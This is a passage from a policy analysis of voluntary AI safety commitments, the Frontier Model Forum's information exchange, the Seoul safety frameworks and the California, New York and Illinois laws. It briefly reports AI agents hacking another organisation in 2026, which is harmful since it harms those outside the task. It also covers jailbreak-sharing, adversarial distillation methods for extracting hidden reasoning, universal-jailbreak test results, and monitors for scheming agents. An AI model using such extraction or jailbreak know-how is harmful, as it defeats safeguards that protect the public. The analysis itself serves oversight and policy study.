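Provenance has by far the highest average, 92 per cent, but half the signatories received full marks there because their flagship models produce no audio or images. Excluding the 36 points that companies earned for promises that did not apply to them lowers the overall average to just under 50 per cent. Public reporting averages 64 per cent and research on societal risks 55 per cent. Red-teaming and work on society's greatest challenges both average 35 per cent.

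Information sharing, the commitment that matters most for coordination, averages 53 per cent. Its four indicators differ widely:

- Every company belonged to a forum on safety standards, because all 16 had joined the Safety Institute's consortium.
- Nine companies (56.3 per cent) scored for sharing information with other companies. One of them is Scale AI, although the paper's own appendix withholds the point.
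- Seven companies (43.8 per cent) belonged to a forum that circulates sensitive information on risks. Six of them qualified through the Frontier Model Forum.
- Two companies (12.5 per cent), OpenAI and Anthropic, scored for sharing non-public information with the government.

Even these figures make the companies look better than the evidence supports, because the study gave points for joining the Forum rather than for any known exchange of information. The Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement only after the study's cut-off, though they may have exchanged warnings informally before then. Meta had claimed to meet the commitment by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues rejected the claim because anything public is already available to rivals. By the end of 2024 nearly every company had done what the text firmly required, which was to join a group,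 but there was little evidence that they had met the more loosely worded part.

The companies' average score for third-party reporting is 34.4 per cent, and eight scored zero: Apple, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The researchers found this surprising, because a company that pays for reports of weaknesses normally wants people to know that it does.

The paper's abstract reports an average score of 17 per cent for model-weight security, with 11 companies at zero. The detailed scores average 23 per cent, with ten companies at zero, because they give Palantir full marks by default, as the researchers did not consider it a frontier developer. Apart from Palantir, the highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, with two points out of three. Meta scored zero. It had announced that it intended to detect insider threats, but there was no evidence that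 it had done so. The commitment matters less for Meta's Llama models, whose weights the company released openly.

### Disclosure and conduct

This kind of score measures what companies publish, which may differ from what they do. Wang and colleagues concede that only the sixth commitment promised public reporting, so a company could have kept the other seven without publishing anything about them. They still think it fair to judge companies by disclosure, because the companies made their promises in public and have spoken in favour of transparency, and because one stated aim of the commitments was public trust. A company can also raise its score by publishing more. Even on the security of model weights, where secrecy has an obvious purpose, at least one company met each indicator, so the others could probably disclose more without making theft easier.

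The argument works well for public reporting, where companies promised disclosure itself, and for bounties, which must be public to attract anyone. It is less convincing for security and for dealings with governments, which companies may have no authority to reveal. A score of zero in those areas means only that outsiders have no evidence of compliance. Rival companies without inside knowledge are also outsiders, so they could not tell a silent signatory that complied from one that did nothing. The commitments therefore lacked the visibility on which the repeated-game models depend.

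Scoring companies on disclosure also gave some of them credit for very little. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each earned the point for external red-teaming by taking part in one public event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. Salesforce reported 19 internal exercises and two external ones but earned nothing for red-teaming, because it did not describe them in enough detail. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

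Most evidence of the companies' conduct comes from journalists. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signatures, quotes Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks the companies' safety work. He judged that most companies technically met most commitments, but often weakly. For example, the bounty programmes of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks and help with misuse. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger named in the commitments. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

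Stein-Perlman also said that OpenAI's bounty programme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues, citing a company document from 2023, gave OpenAI the point for covering such problems, and it had the highest score in their study. Unless the programme changed in the second half of 2024, one of the two assessments is wrong.

With a yes-or-no indicator, a company also earns the same point whether it red-teams a model for a week or for six months. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o, released in 2024, in a single week. Grant Fergusson of the digital policy group EPIC complained that outsiders don't know what the companies test for or what they find.

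The study also cannot show how much the companies did because of the commitments. It has no scores from before July 2023, and many of the promised activities were already in the companies' interest. For instance, all 16 signatories reported their models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise the models. Prem Trivedi of the think tank New America told FedScoop that the commitments were broad and not "game-changing". The better argument for the commitments is that they put pressure on companies to account for their actions. Google published a progress update in 2023, and Salesforce did so in 2024. Wang and colleagues praise Anthropic for a web page that matches each of its promises to what it has done. They recommend that future commitments state what counts as fulfilling them, fit each company's role in the industry, and require public reports, for example six months after signing.

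### After January 2025

The Biden administration had said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", which was the closest thing the commitments had to enforcement. Between the election and the administration's departure on 20 January 2025, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep the commitments. Inflection and Scale AI said yes, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce did not answer the question, instead sending general statements about responsible AI or working with the new government. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

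Companies had political reasons not to praise a departing president, so their silence about his programme is weak evidence that they meant to drop their safety work. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought it unlikely that companies would stop investing in much of what they had promised. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution expected the federal government to put less pressure on them to act in the public interest.

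President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody rescinded the companies' commitments, which were separate from it. The commitments were meant to last until regulations on the same issues took effect, so they still applied after Biden left office, but no one then in office had undertaken to remind the companies of them. The White House Accord that companies signed under Trump in September 2026 is also voluntary.

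## The Frontier Model Forum and its exchange of threat information, 2023–2026

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, five days after the White House announced its commitments. The four companies were among the seven signatories, and the second commitment called for a forum of this kind. According to The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety*, they pledged to share good practice with one another, lawmakers and researchers. Twenty months later, the Forum's members also agreed to warn each other privately about attacks and dangerous capabilities, which the White House had only asked companies to "work toward".

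### Members, money and governance

Campus Technology (2023) reported that the founders invited other companies to join if they built and deployed frontier models, were dedicated to safety and would share research. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024 and are still the only members besides the four founders, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page. Applicants must show that they can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, have a record of safety work, and intend to contribute.

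The capability test is fairly generous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a developer some months behind the leader can still qualify. xAI and the best Chinese laboratories would probably pass. The other two criteria leave more to the Forum's judgement.

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American tax category for trade associations, though it has a policy against lobbying. Its members fund it through fees. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) reports revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $3 million on compute and infrastructure every hour and a half. Exchanging warnings is cheap, and the members' own experts do much of the technical work, so a small budget doesn't prove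 a lack of effort, but the Forum could hardly test its members' models on that money.

Executive director Chris Meserole runs the Forum, overseen by a board on which each member has one seat. Four of the six directors listed in the annual report hold policy or public-affairs posts in their companies. People in those posts can probably agree on a common text more easily than on a later release date.

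In the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, the founders also promised an advisory board with a range of backgrounds and perspectives. A 2024 version of the Forum's mission page still included this promise, but the current version doesn't mention the board. According to the Forum's current description of its governance, only the companies' representatives oversee it.

### What the AI Safety Fund has paid out

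In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum's four founders announced a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research (*Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*). Part of the money came from philanthropists: Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the McGovern and Packard foundations. The annual report doesn't list how much each donor gave, so it is unclear how much the companies contributed.

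The fund has made two rounds of grants. The first gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and the second, in November 2025, gave just over $5.2 million to 11. Together they come to about $9.2 million, a little over three quarters of the $12 million the annual report gives for the whole initiative. In the same report, Meserole writes that the Forum "allocated more than $10m", a figure he repeated to Congress in June 2026. The difference may be running costs or money set aside for later grants. The Forum says it will spend the remainder on narrow projects that address urgent research problems.

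The fund was slow to pay by the standards of the field. It asked for proposals late in 2024, received more than 100, and paid the winners about a year later, by which time the companies had released several new models. Its first administrator, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum then took over managing the fund.

In its first round of grants, the fund chose which researchers to approach and paid only for work on models that companies had already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The grants therefore gave outsiders no way to examine a model before its release.

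With a grant from the fund, the research group SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on how to solve practical problems in virus research. Safety teams at any company can use it, so rivals can compare their models' dangerous capabilities on the same scale. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, but had not released them by the end of 2025 because reviewers were still checking whether the prompts would help attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a wider range of projects for the second round, from monitors for AI agents that scheme against their users to automated attacks on models' biological safeguards.

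### The agreement of March 2025

The Forum's early information sharing was more limited. It helped notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models. These are the clearest cases in which the sender is named, but both companies made the material public anyway.

The agreement that the Frontier Model Forum announced on 28 March 2025 lets members exchange information they do not publish, in three categories:

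| Category | What members may share | How a rival could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Ways to defeat a model's safeguards or corrupt it, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data | Try the same attack on its own model and fix the flaw |
| Threats | Signs that someone is trying to break into a model or manipulate it, such as a suspected attacker's identity or methods | Look for the same attacker in its own systems |
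| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could do harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously | Test its own models for the same ability |

The third category matters most for the race models. In Fudenberg and Koh's work, secrecy undermines restraint. A member that warned the others about a dangerous ability in an unreleased model would shorten the period of secrecy, but it would also reveal how far its research had got, which is a strong commercial reason to wait. The voluntary agreement lets members share such warnings but does not require them to.

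Only members may receive the information, and they may use it only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response* (2026) lists nine permitted uses. For instance, a company may use a rival's warning to spot attackers, design tests, repair its own systems or plan for emergencies. It may also train a model on shared material to close a known safety gap, but it may not use a report of a new hacking ability to build a better hacking model. This rule is hard to enforce because researchers can't forget what they have learned is possible.

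None of the nine uses concerns when to release a model. A company might classify a delay under the use that covers internal policies, but the list mostly describes how to make a model safer to release.

The members' lawyers and experts limited the agreement to major dangers to national security and public safety, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Bias and most harms to individual users, which the White House commitments covered, appear to fall outside it. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep the exchange confidential, protect the companies' intellectual property and comply with competition law. But the legal limits were still uncertain more than a year later. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) called for clear guidance on what companies may tell each other under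 antitrust and export-control law.

### What the members say they exchanged

The progress update of 16 February 2026 is the Frontier Model Forum's main account of the first year. It lists security vulnerabilities, improved safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks among the things members shared. The Forum also used the exchange to write guidance and build test datasets for dual-use prompts on cyber and biological risks, which could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker.

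All of these examples concern defences. The Forum says in general terms that members shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, but it doesn't describe any warning about a capability of concern. It also gives no totals and doesn't say how soon warnings followed discoveries or whether any company changed or delayed a release as a result.

In February the Forum wrote that the shared information had "supported firms' efforts" to make their models safer. By May it was making the stronger claim that the exchange had produced actual improvements at member companies, but it still gave no case. The need to keep jailbreaks from attackers is a weak reason to withhold summary figures, since attackers would learn little from the number of warnings in a year or the usual delay before a fix. The Forum meets only half of the test for private exchange on the ladder of coordination, because it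 has a signed agreement but no published case that outsiders can trace.

In its February update, the Forum also announced plans to test the exchange with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers, and to build channels with governments. In May 2026 it was still describing the exchange as a pilot among its six members.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The brief that the Forum published on 12 May 2026 separates three activities that writers on AI policy often confuse:

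| Activity | What starts it | Who is involved | The Forum's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | No particular event; it is continuous | Companies, researchers and governments, telling one another what they have learned | Runs a channel for its members |
| Incident reporting | An event that meets a set definition | A company, which notifies a public authority, usually because the law requires it | None where reports are mandatory |
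| Incident response | The discovery of an incident | The company's own staff, with outside experts and sometimes officials, who contain the damage | Members may use shared warnings to improve their plans |

The statement about mandatory reports comes from slides that the Frontier Model Forum presented two days later at NIST, the American standards institute.

The Forum argues that companies should share near misses voluntarily, such as a jailbreak that a company finds and fixes before anyone exploits it. Such an event may be too minor to report to the authorities, but a rival whose model has the same weakness would benefit from a warning. The Forum also warns against rules that would require a company to tell the regulator about any problem it discloses to a rival, arguing that companies would then withhold these warnings.

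That argument is plausible, but the companies that pay the Forum's fees would also have to file the reports, so they have an interest in keeping the duties narrow. And if members share near misses only among themselves, regulators and non-members may not learn about a weakness until it has caused enough damage to count as an incident.

Others wanted a wider channel for failures of this kind. In August 2026, members of an alliance of more than 120 organisations, led by the chipmaker Nvidia, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. It would take confidential reports of incidents and near misses, notify the organisations affected, and prevent any single company from controlling the findings. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, the Linux Foundation, which supports the plan, said there was no widely adopted community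 framework for sharing AI operational failures confidentially. SAFE's backers had an interest in promoting their proposal, but the Forum's exchange does not contradict this claim. Although the exchange was already running, it had only six members, and its categories fit attacks on a model better than mistakes that an AI agent makes by itself.

### Rivals who copy models

The most specific report of how companies later used the channel concerns model copying rather than jailbreaks. On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun to share information through the Forum about attempts to copy their models. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, but it is useful evidence because it names the companies and the purpose. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop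 Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a national-security think tank, describes the arrangement as an announced plan that would include public reports on Chinese copying.

This kind of copying works by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Companies distil their own large models to make smaller and cheaper ones. The Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains how outsiders do it without permission. They ask a company's model many questions and train their own model on the answers. The most useful answers include the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Companies usually hide most of it, so copiers ask the model to explain each step, to correct a sample of reasoning, or to grade another model's answer and justify the grade.

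Copying is difficult to detect because ordinary users make all of these requests too. A company that sees only its own traffic may mistake a copier for a busy customer. Two companies would have a better chance of noticing a pattern if they compared suspicious accounts.

The Forum presents copying as a safety problem because the new model gains the original's abilities without most of its safeguards. Meserole told Congress that hostile states could use the copied abilities for cyberattacks, and that anyone could misuse a copied model once its developer released it openly. Both dangers are serious if the model can find flaws in the software that runs a power grid.

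The commercial motive is just as clear. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* describes the effort as a defence of the companies' commercial edge against Chinese rivals that undercut their prices. Bloomberg reports that the three companies look for copying that breaks their terms of service, but those terms are a poor guide to danger, since a rival can break them by copying a model's skill at arithmetic. A programme designed only for safety would concentrate on dangerous abilities and treat American and Chinese copiers alike.

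Both motives are probably real, and the same information serves both, so the exchange is weak evidence that rivals will cooperate when safety requires a sacrifice. A company that reports a copier to its competitors gives up almost nothing and protects its own sales. Askell and colleagues would expect cooperation to begin in cases like this. In Armstrong's model, slowing the copiers could make the leaders safer, because a larger lead leaves more room for caution. But it would not change the small gaps between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which put pressure on each to release early.

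Competition law may limit this exchange too. Meserole wrote in a footnote to his testimony that more guidance on distillation would be especially valuable, which suggests the companies were unsure how much they could tell each other.

### A working channel or a publisher of guidance

The best argument for the Forum is that it built the only working channel between rivals. Getting six competitors to sign the same agreement took a year of legal work, and no law required any of them to sign. The Forum says that information has moved through the channel, and Bloomberg's sources say that this includes information about copying. In the autumn of 2026, the members also jointly produced a scale for rating jailbreaks.

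The scale covers jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. Assessors score each one from zero to three on four questions: how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it opens up, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that the first score limits the rest. A jailbreak that only helps someone flood a website with traffic gets a low rating, because criminals already sell that service. The final rating runs from low to critical.

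A common scale makes warnings more useful because a company that receives 50 jailbreaks can fix the worst ones first. The scale is still a draft. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* invites comments until 21 December 2026 and says the Forum will test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. Officials from five members praise the scale in the announcement. None are from Meta, though that alone doesn't mean Meta objects. Tom's Hardware notes that the draft closely resembles one Anthropic proposed in July, but found no confirmation that Anthropic's work was the source. If it was, this would be an example of one company's practice spreading to its rivals.

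Critics can point out that most of the Forum's visible output is guidance. By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs, five technical reports and five comments to government bodies, on subjects from red-teaming to the security of AI agents. Only two of its news items dealt with the information exchange. This count is skewed in the critics' favour, because guidance is meant to be public and warnings are not. Guidance can also coordinate companies. A May 2025 brief, for example, describes an emerging consensus among developers on when a model's biological abilities call for further tests or stronger safeguards. However, a company can help write such a brief without changing its own practices.

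A test of the companies' safeguards gives the critics firmer support. FAR.AI, a research group that has received a grant from the AI Safety Fund, tried 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models and published the results in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It defined a universal jailbreak as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or hacking. It found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 448 for Grok 4.5, made by xAI, which is not a member of the Forum.

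Google had been party to the agreement for 16 months by then. FAR.AI built its attacks from published techniques and said that other frontier developers already defended against them, so Google had little need for a confidential warning. The test shows that a member can have access to its rivals' warnings and still release a model with well-known weaknesses, though it can't show how Gemini would have done without the exchange. The agreement, as the Forum describes it, doesn't oblige members to fix such weaknesses.

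A body that could require fixes would need common standards and a way to check that developers meet them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a separate standards body for AI safety, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. This plan suggests that three of the Forum's four founders do not expect the Forum to provide these.

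## The Seoul safety frameworks and the laws that followed, 2024–2026

On 21 May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. The companies promised to hold back a model in extreme cases, a promise that the White House commitments had not included ten months earlier. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Legislators have since made parts of these commitments compulsory, first in the European Union and California and, from January 2027, in New York and Illinois.

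### What the companies promised in Seoul

The 16 companies were more varied than the White House signatories. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed, as did xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. The others were Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics and the Technology Innovation Institute. Magic, Nvidia and two more Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records the last additions on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit.

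Under the central promise of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as archived by AGORA, each company sets thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explains how it chose them. It tests how close each model comes to those thresholds, applies safeguards, and continues only if it judges that the remaining risk is below them. In the extreme, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

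The promise therefore applies to the risk that remains after safeguards. A company may release a model that could help someone make a weapon if it believes its filters will prevent that use, so the promise's value depends heavily on how honestly the company judges its own filters.

The companies also kept much of their freedom. Each sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and decides whether a model has crossed them. It may change its approach if it publishes its reasons. The duties apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a signatory that has fallen behind could argue that it has nothing to assess.

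The Seoul text repeats all eight White House commitments in shortened form and calls them current best practices, so xAI accepted them too.

An early comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, called the promise more real than almost any other a company could make. But its author noted that hardly anyone checked what the existing frameworks contained or whether companies followed them, and warned that a basically meaningless framework might go unnoticed. The author also regretted that the text didn't mention internal deployment, in which a company uses a model for its own work, perhaps long before release.

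### Who published a framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when the summit met. Anthropic's dates from September 2023. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR counted twelve companies with frameworks, so at least eight of the 20 signatories did not publish on time. An older version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eleven of the twelve and puts Nvidia among the companies without a framework, so Nvidia was the last of the twelve to publish. The same version labels xAI's document a draft.

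The count had not changed by December 2025:

| Position in December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Had published a safety framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Had published something narrower (2) | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| Had published no framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

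Mistral and Zhipu still had no safety framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). All seven leading American developers had one, so most of the companies that broke this promise were not those closest to the frontier.

However, only six of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison had all three elements needed to match the Seoul text fully: thresholds, a condition for halting deployment and a condition for halting development. These six were from Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's framework had none of the three. It dealt with malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, which are real harms but hardly the "severe risks" the companies had in mind in Seoul.

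METR counted only capability thresholds, but the Seoul text allows other kinds, such as risk estimates, so a framework without a capability threshold may still comply. A missing halt condition is harder to excuse because the companies explicitly promised to have a process for that case.

### One risk in three frameworks

Almost every framework covers biological weapons, so they are the best subject for a comparison. The table uses the versions in force in late 2025, as quoted by METR:

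| | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company measures | What the model can do | What the model can do | How often the model answers forbidden questions |
| Lower threshold | Significant help for people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, in making or obtaining a weapon and using it | Meaningful help for novices with a basic relevant background in creating a known threat | Release only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions |
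| Upper threshold | Substantial help for the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | Helping an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the production of one without human intervention | None yet |
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Biological and chemical | Biological and chemical |

Anthropic and OpenAI set their lower thresholds at roughly the same point, where a model lets someone with modest training do what now takes an expert, and both require stronger safeguards from then on. Their upper thresholds differ. Anthropic's depends on whether the model helps a state, and OpenAI's on whether the result is a new agent or one made without human involvement. A model could therefore cross one upper threshold without crossing the other.

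Even the lower thresholds are hard to compare, because "significant" and "meaningful" have no agreed size. Safety teams at both companies could get the same score for the same model on the Virology Capabilities Test and still disagree about whether it had crossed the lower threshold, since neither company's threshold is defined by a score.

The frameworks also use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, and Amazon with publicly available research and existing tools, "such as internet search". If a rival has already released a model that gives novices dangerous help, a new model that gives the same help is just as dangerous by OpenAI's measure. By Amazon's, someone could argue that the rival's model is now an existing tool and that the new one adds little. Each competitor's release would then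 raise the risk needed to reach the threshold.

xAI's rule can't be placed on the same scale at all. It tests the safeguard and leaves the underlying ability unmeasured, so a model with expert knowledge of pathogens passes if it refuses often enough. The figure has the advantage that an outsider with the same questions could check it. But 1 in 20 is generous to an attacker who can rephrase. If every attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, 20 attempts would succeed at least once 64 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a model may refuse some questions however often people ask them, so this only illustrates the problem.

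Such comparisons also go out of date quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since 2023, five of them from February 2026 or later.

### An independent grading

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked seven outside experts to grade nine developers on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. For safety frameworks the reviewers used four criteria, which the research organisation SaferAI had developed:

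- Risk identification: does the company look for dangers systematically, for instance through red-teaming and detailed threat scenarios?
- Risk analysis and evaluation: does it turn the risk it will tolerate into measurable thresholds that trigger specific responses?
- Risk treatment: does it have adequate safeguards, positive evidence that a model is safe, and monitoring throughout the model's life?
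- Risk governance: is it clear who is responsible, and does anyone independent oversee them?

| Developer | Grade for its safety framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | C− |
| xAI | D |
| Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai | D− |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

The reviewers' main complaint was that companies rarely put numbers on their thresholds, so outsiders can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. They also doubted that anyone inside the companies could enforce the frameworks. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment independently of the executives. xAI has not said who decides. Reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened their promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

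The grades are rough. The Future of Life Institute set no fixed weights for the four criteria, averaged the reviewers' marks and kept the individual marks confidential. Alibaba and Z.ai have no published framework but came only one step below xAI, which has one, because some reviewers gave credit for signing commitments and having safety teams. The institute also has its own policy position, and elsewhere in the index it credits companies that endorse a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. But outside reviewers gave the marks, and the ranking largely agrees with METR's count of what the frameworks contain. One-step differences mean little, but it is probably more significant that no company earned better than B− two years after Seoul.

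### The EU code of practice

The European Union was the first to attach legal duties to this kind of promise. Its AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. A voluntary code of practice, published three weeks earlier, gives developers a way to show compliance. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to developers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk".

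The code's safety requirements are more specific than the Seoul text. Signatories must consider four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. They must also define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that had signed the whole code by September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it called other parts of the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and said the copyright rules went too far. Meta declined to sign, and none of the leading Chinese developers is on the list.

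A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the Act. Meta has to show by other means that it complies, as the European Commission explains in its answers to developers, and xAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright. Signing mainly makes compliance easier. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

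Six of the seven leading American developers have thus accepted the same written safety standard, which is further than they had got by themselves. On the ladder of coordination, this is close to a common standard with outside checks. However, independent experts wrote the standard under a mandate from the Commission, and each company is committed to the Commission rather than to the other companies. Signing is also weak evidence of good practice. Mistral signed every chapter and xAI signed the one on safety, yet the institute's reviewers gave Mistral's framework an F and xAI's a D.

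### California, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first state bill aimed at catastrophic risks from AI to become law, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* explains the law's two tests of size. A company is a frontier developer if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. It is a large frontier developer if it also has annual revenue above $500 million. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage,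 in a single incident.

SB 53 changes developers' legal position most by requiring them to "comply with" their own frameworks. A company that ignores its framework breaks the law in California, whereas under the Seoul commitments it risked embarrassment. But the company still writes the framework, and SB 53 does not prescribe how strict it must be. The law may therefore reward vague drafting, because an exact threshold is much easier for the state to enforce than a promise to "consider appropriate measures".

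Critics have also called the law's enforcement weak. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law does protect whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

The best argument for SB 53 is that it was meant to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the dilemma: AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad practice, but waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and makes them disclose enough for later laws to improve on. This is reasonable as long as the law covers the important events. That condition wasn't met in the first serious test, when OpenAI's agents hacked another organisation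 in the summer of 2026 and the law didn't apply (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State senator Scott Wiener called the gap a mistake. Newsom had earlier vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, though the company would have preferred a federal law. A company that already publishes a framework loses little when the law requires one, and it gains if its rivals have to do the same. That incentive doesn't make the endorsement insincere. Askell and colleagues expected regulation to help for much the same reason.

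New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same size tests. It applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, wherever those companies are based, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Large developers must publish a framework, review it every year and register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours.

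The California and New York laws both cover internal use, which was missing from the Seoul text, according to the forum comment. Large developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. California's SB 53 sets a three-month interval but lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule. New York requires the summaries every three months, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Officials could learn early about a dangerous unreleased model from these summaries, but the summaries do nothing to reduce the secrecy between rivals that worries Fudenberg and Koh.

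New York's registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The fines are small for companies of this size, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a finding that a company broke its own safety rules would probably hurt it more.

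Illinois's SB 315 also starts at the beginning of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes its requirements as similar to California's, with the addition of independent compliance audits. These audits fill the gap that ARI criticised. In September 2026 Newsom signed two California bills on auditing. SB 813 creates a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a registry of auditors and rules on their independence. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said industry can't "simply grade its own homework" (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

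More laws may follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that bills in Michigan and Massachusetts also centre on published frameworks, and says that the state laws are inspiring a possible federal bill. On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations for further laws, including safety standards and emergency powers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

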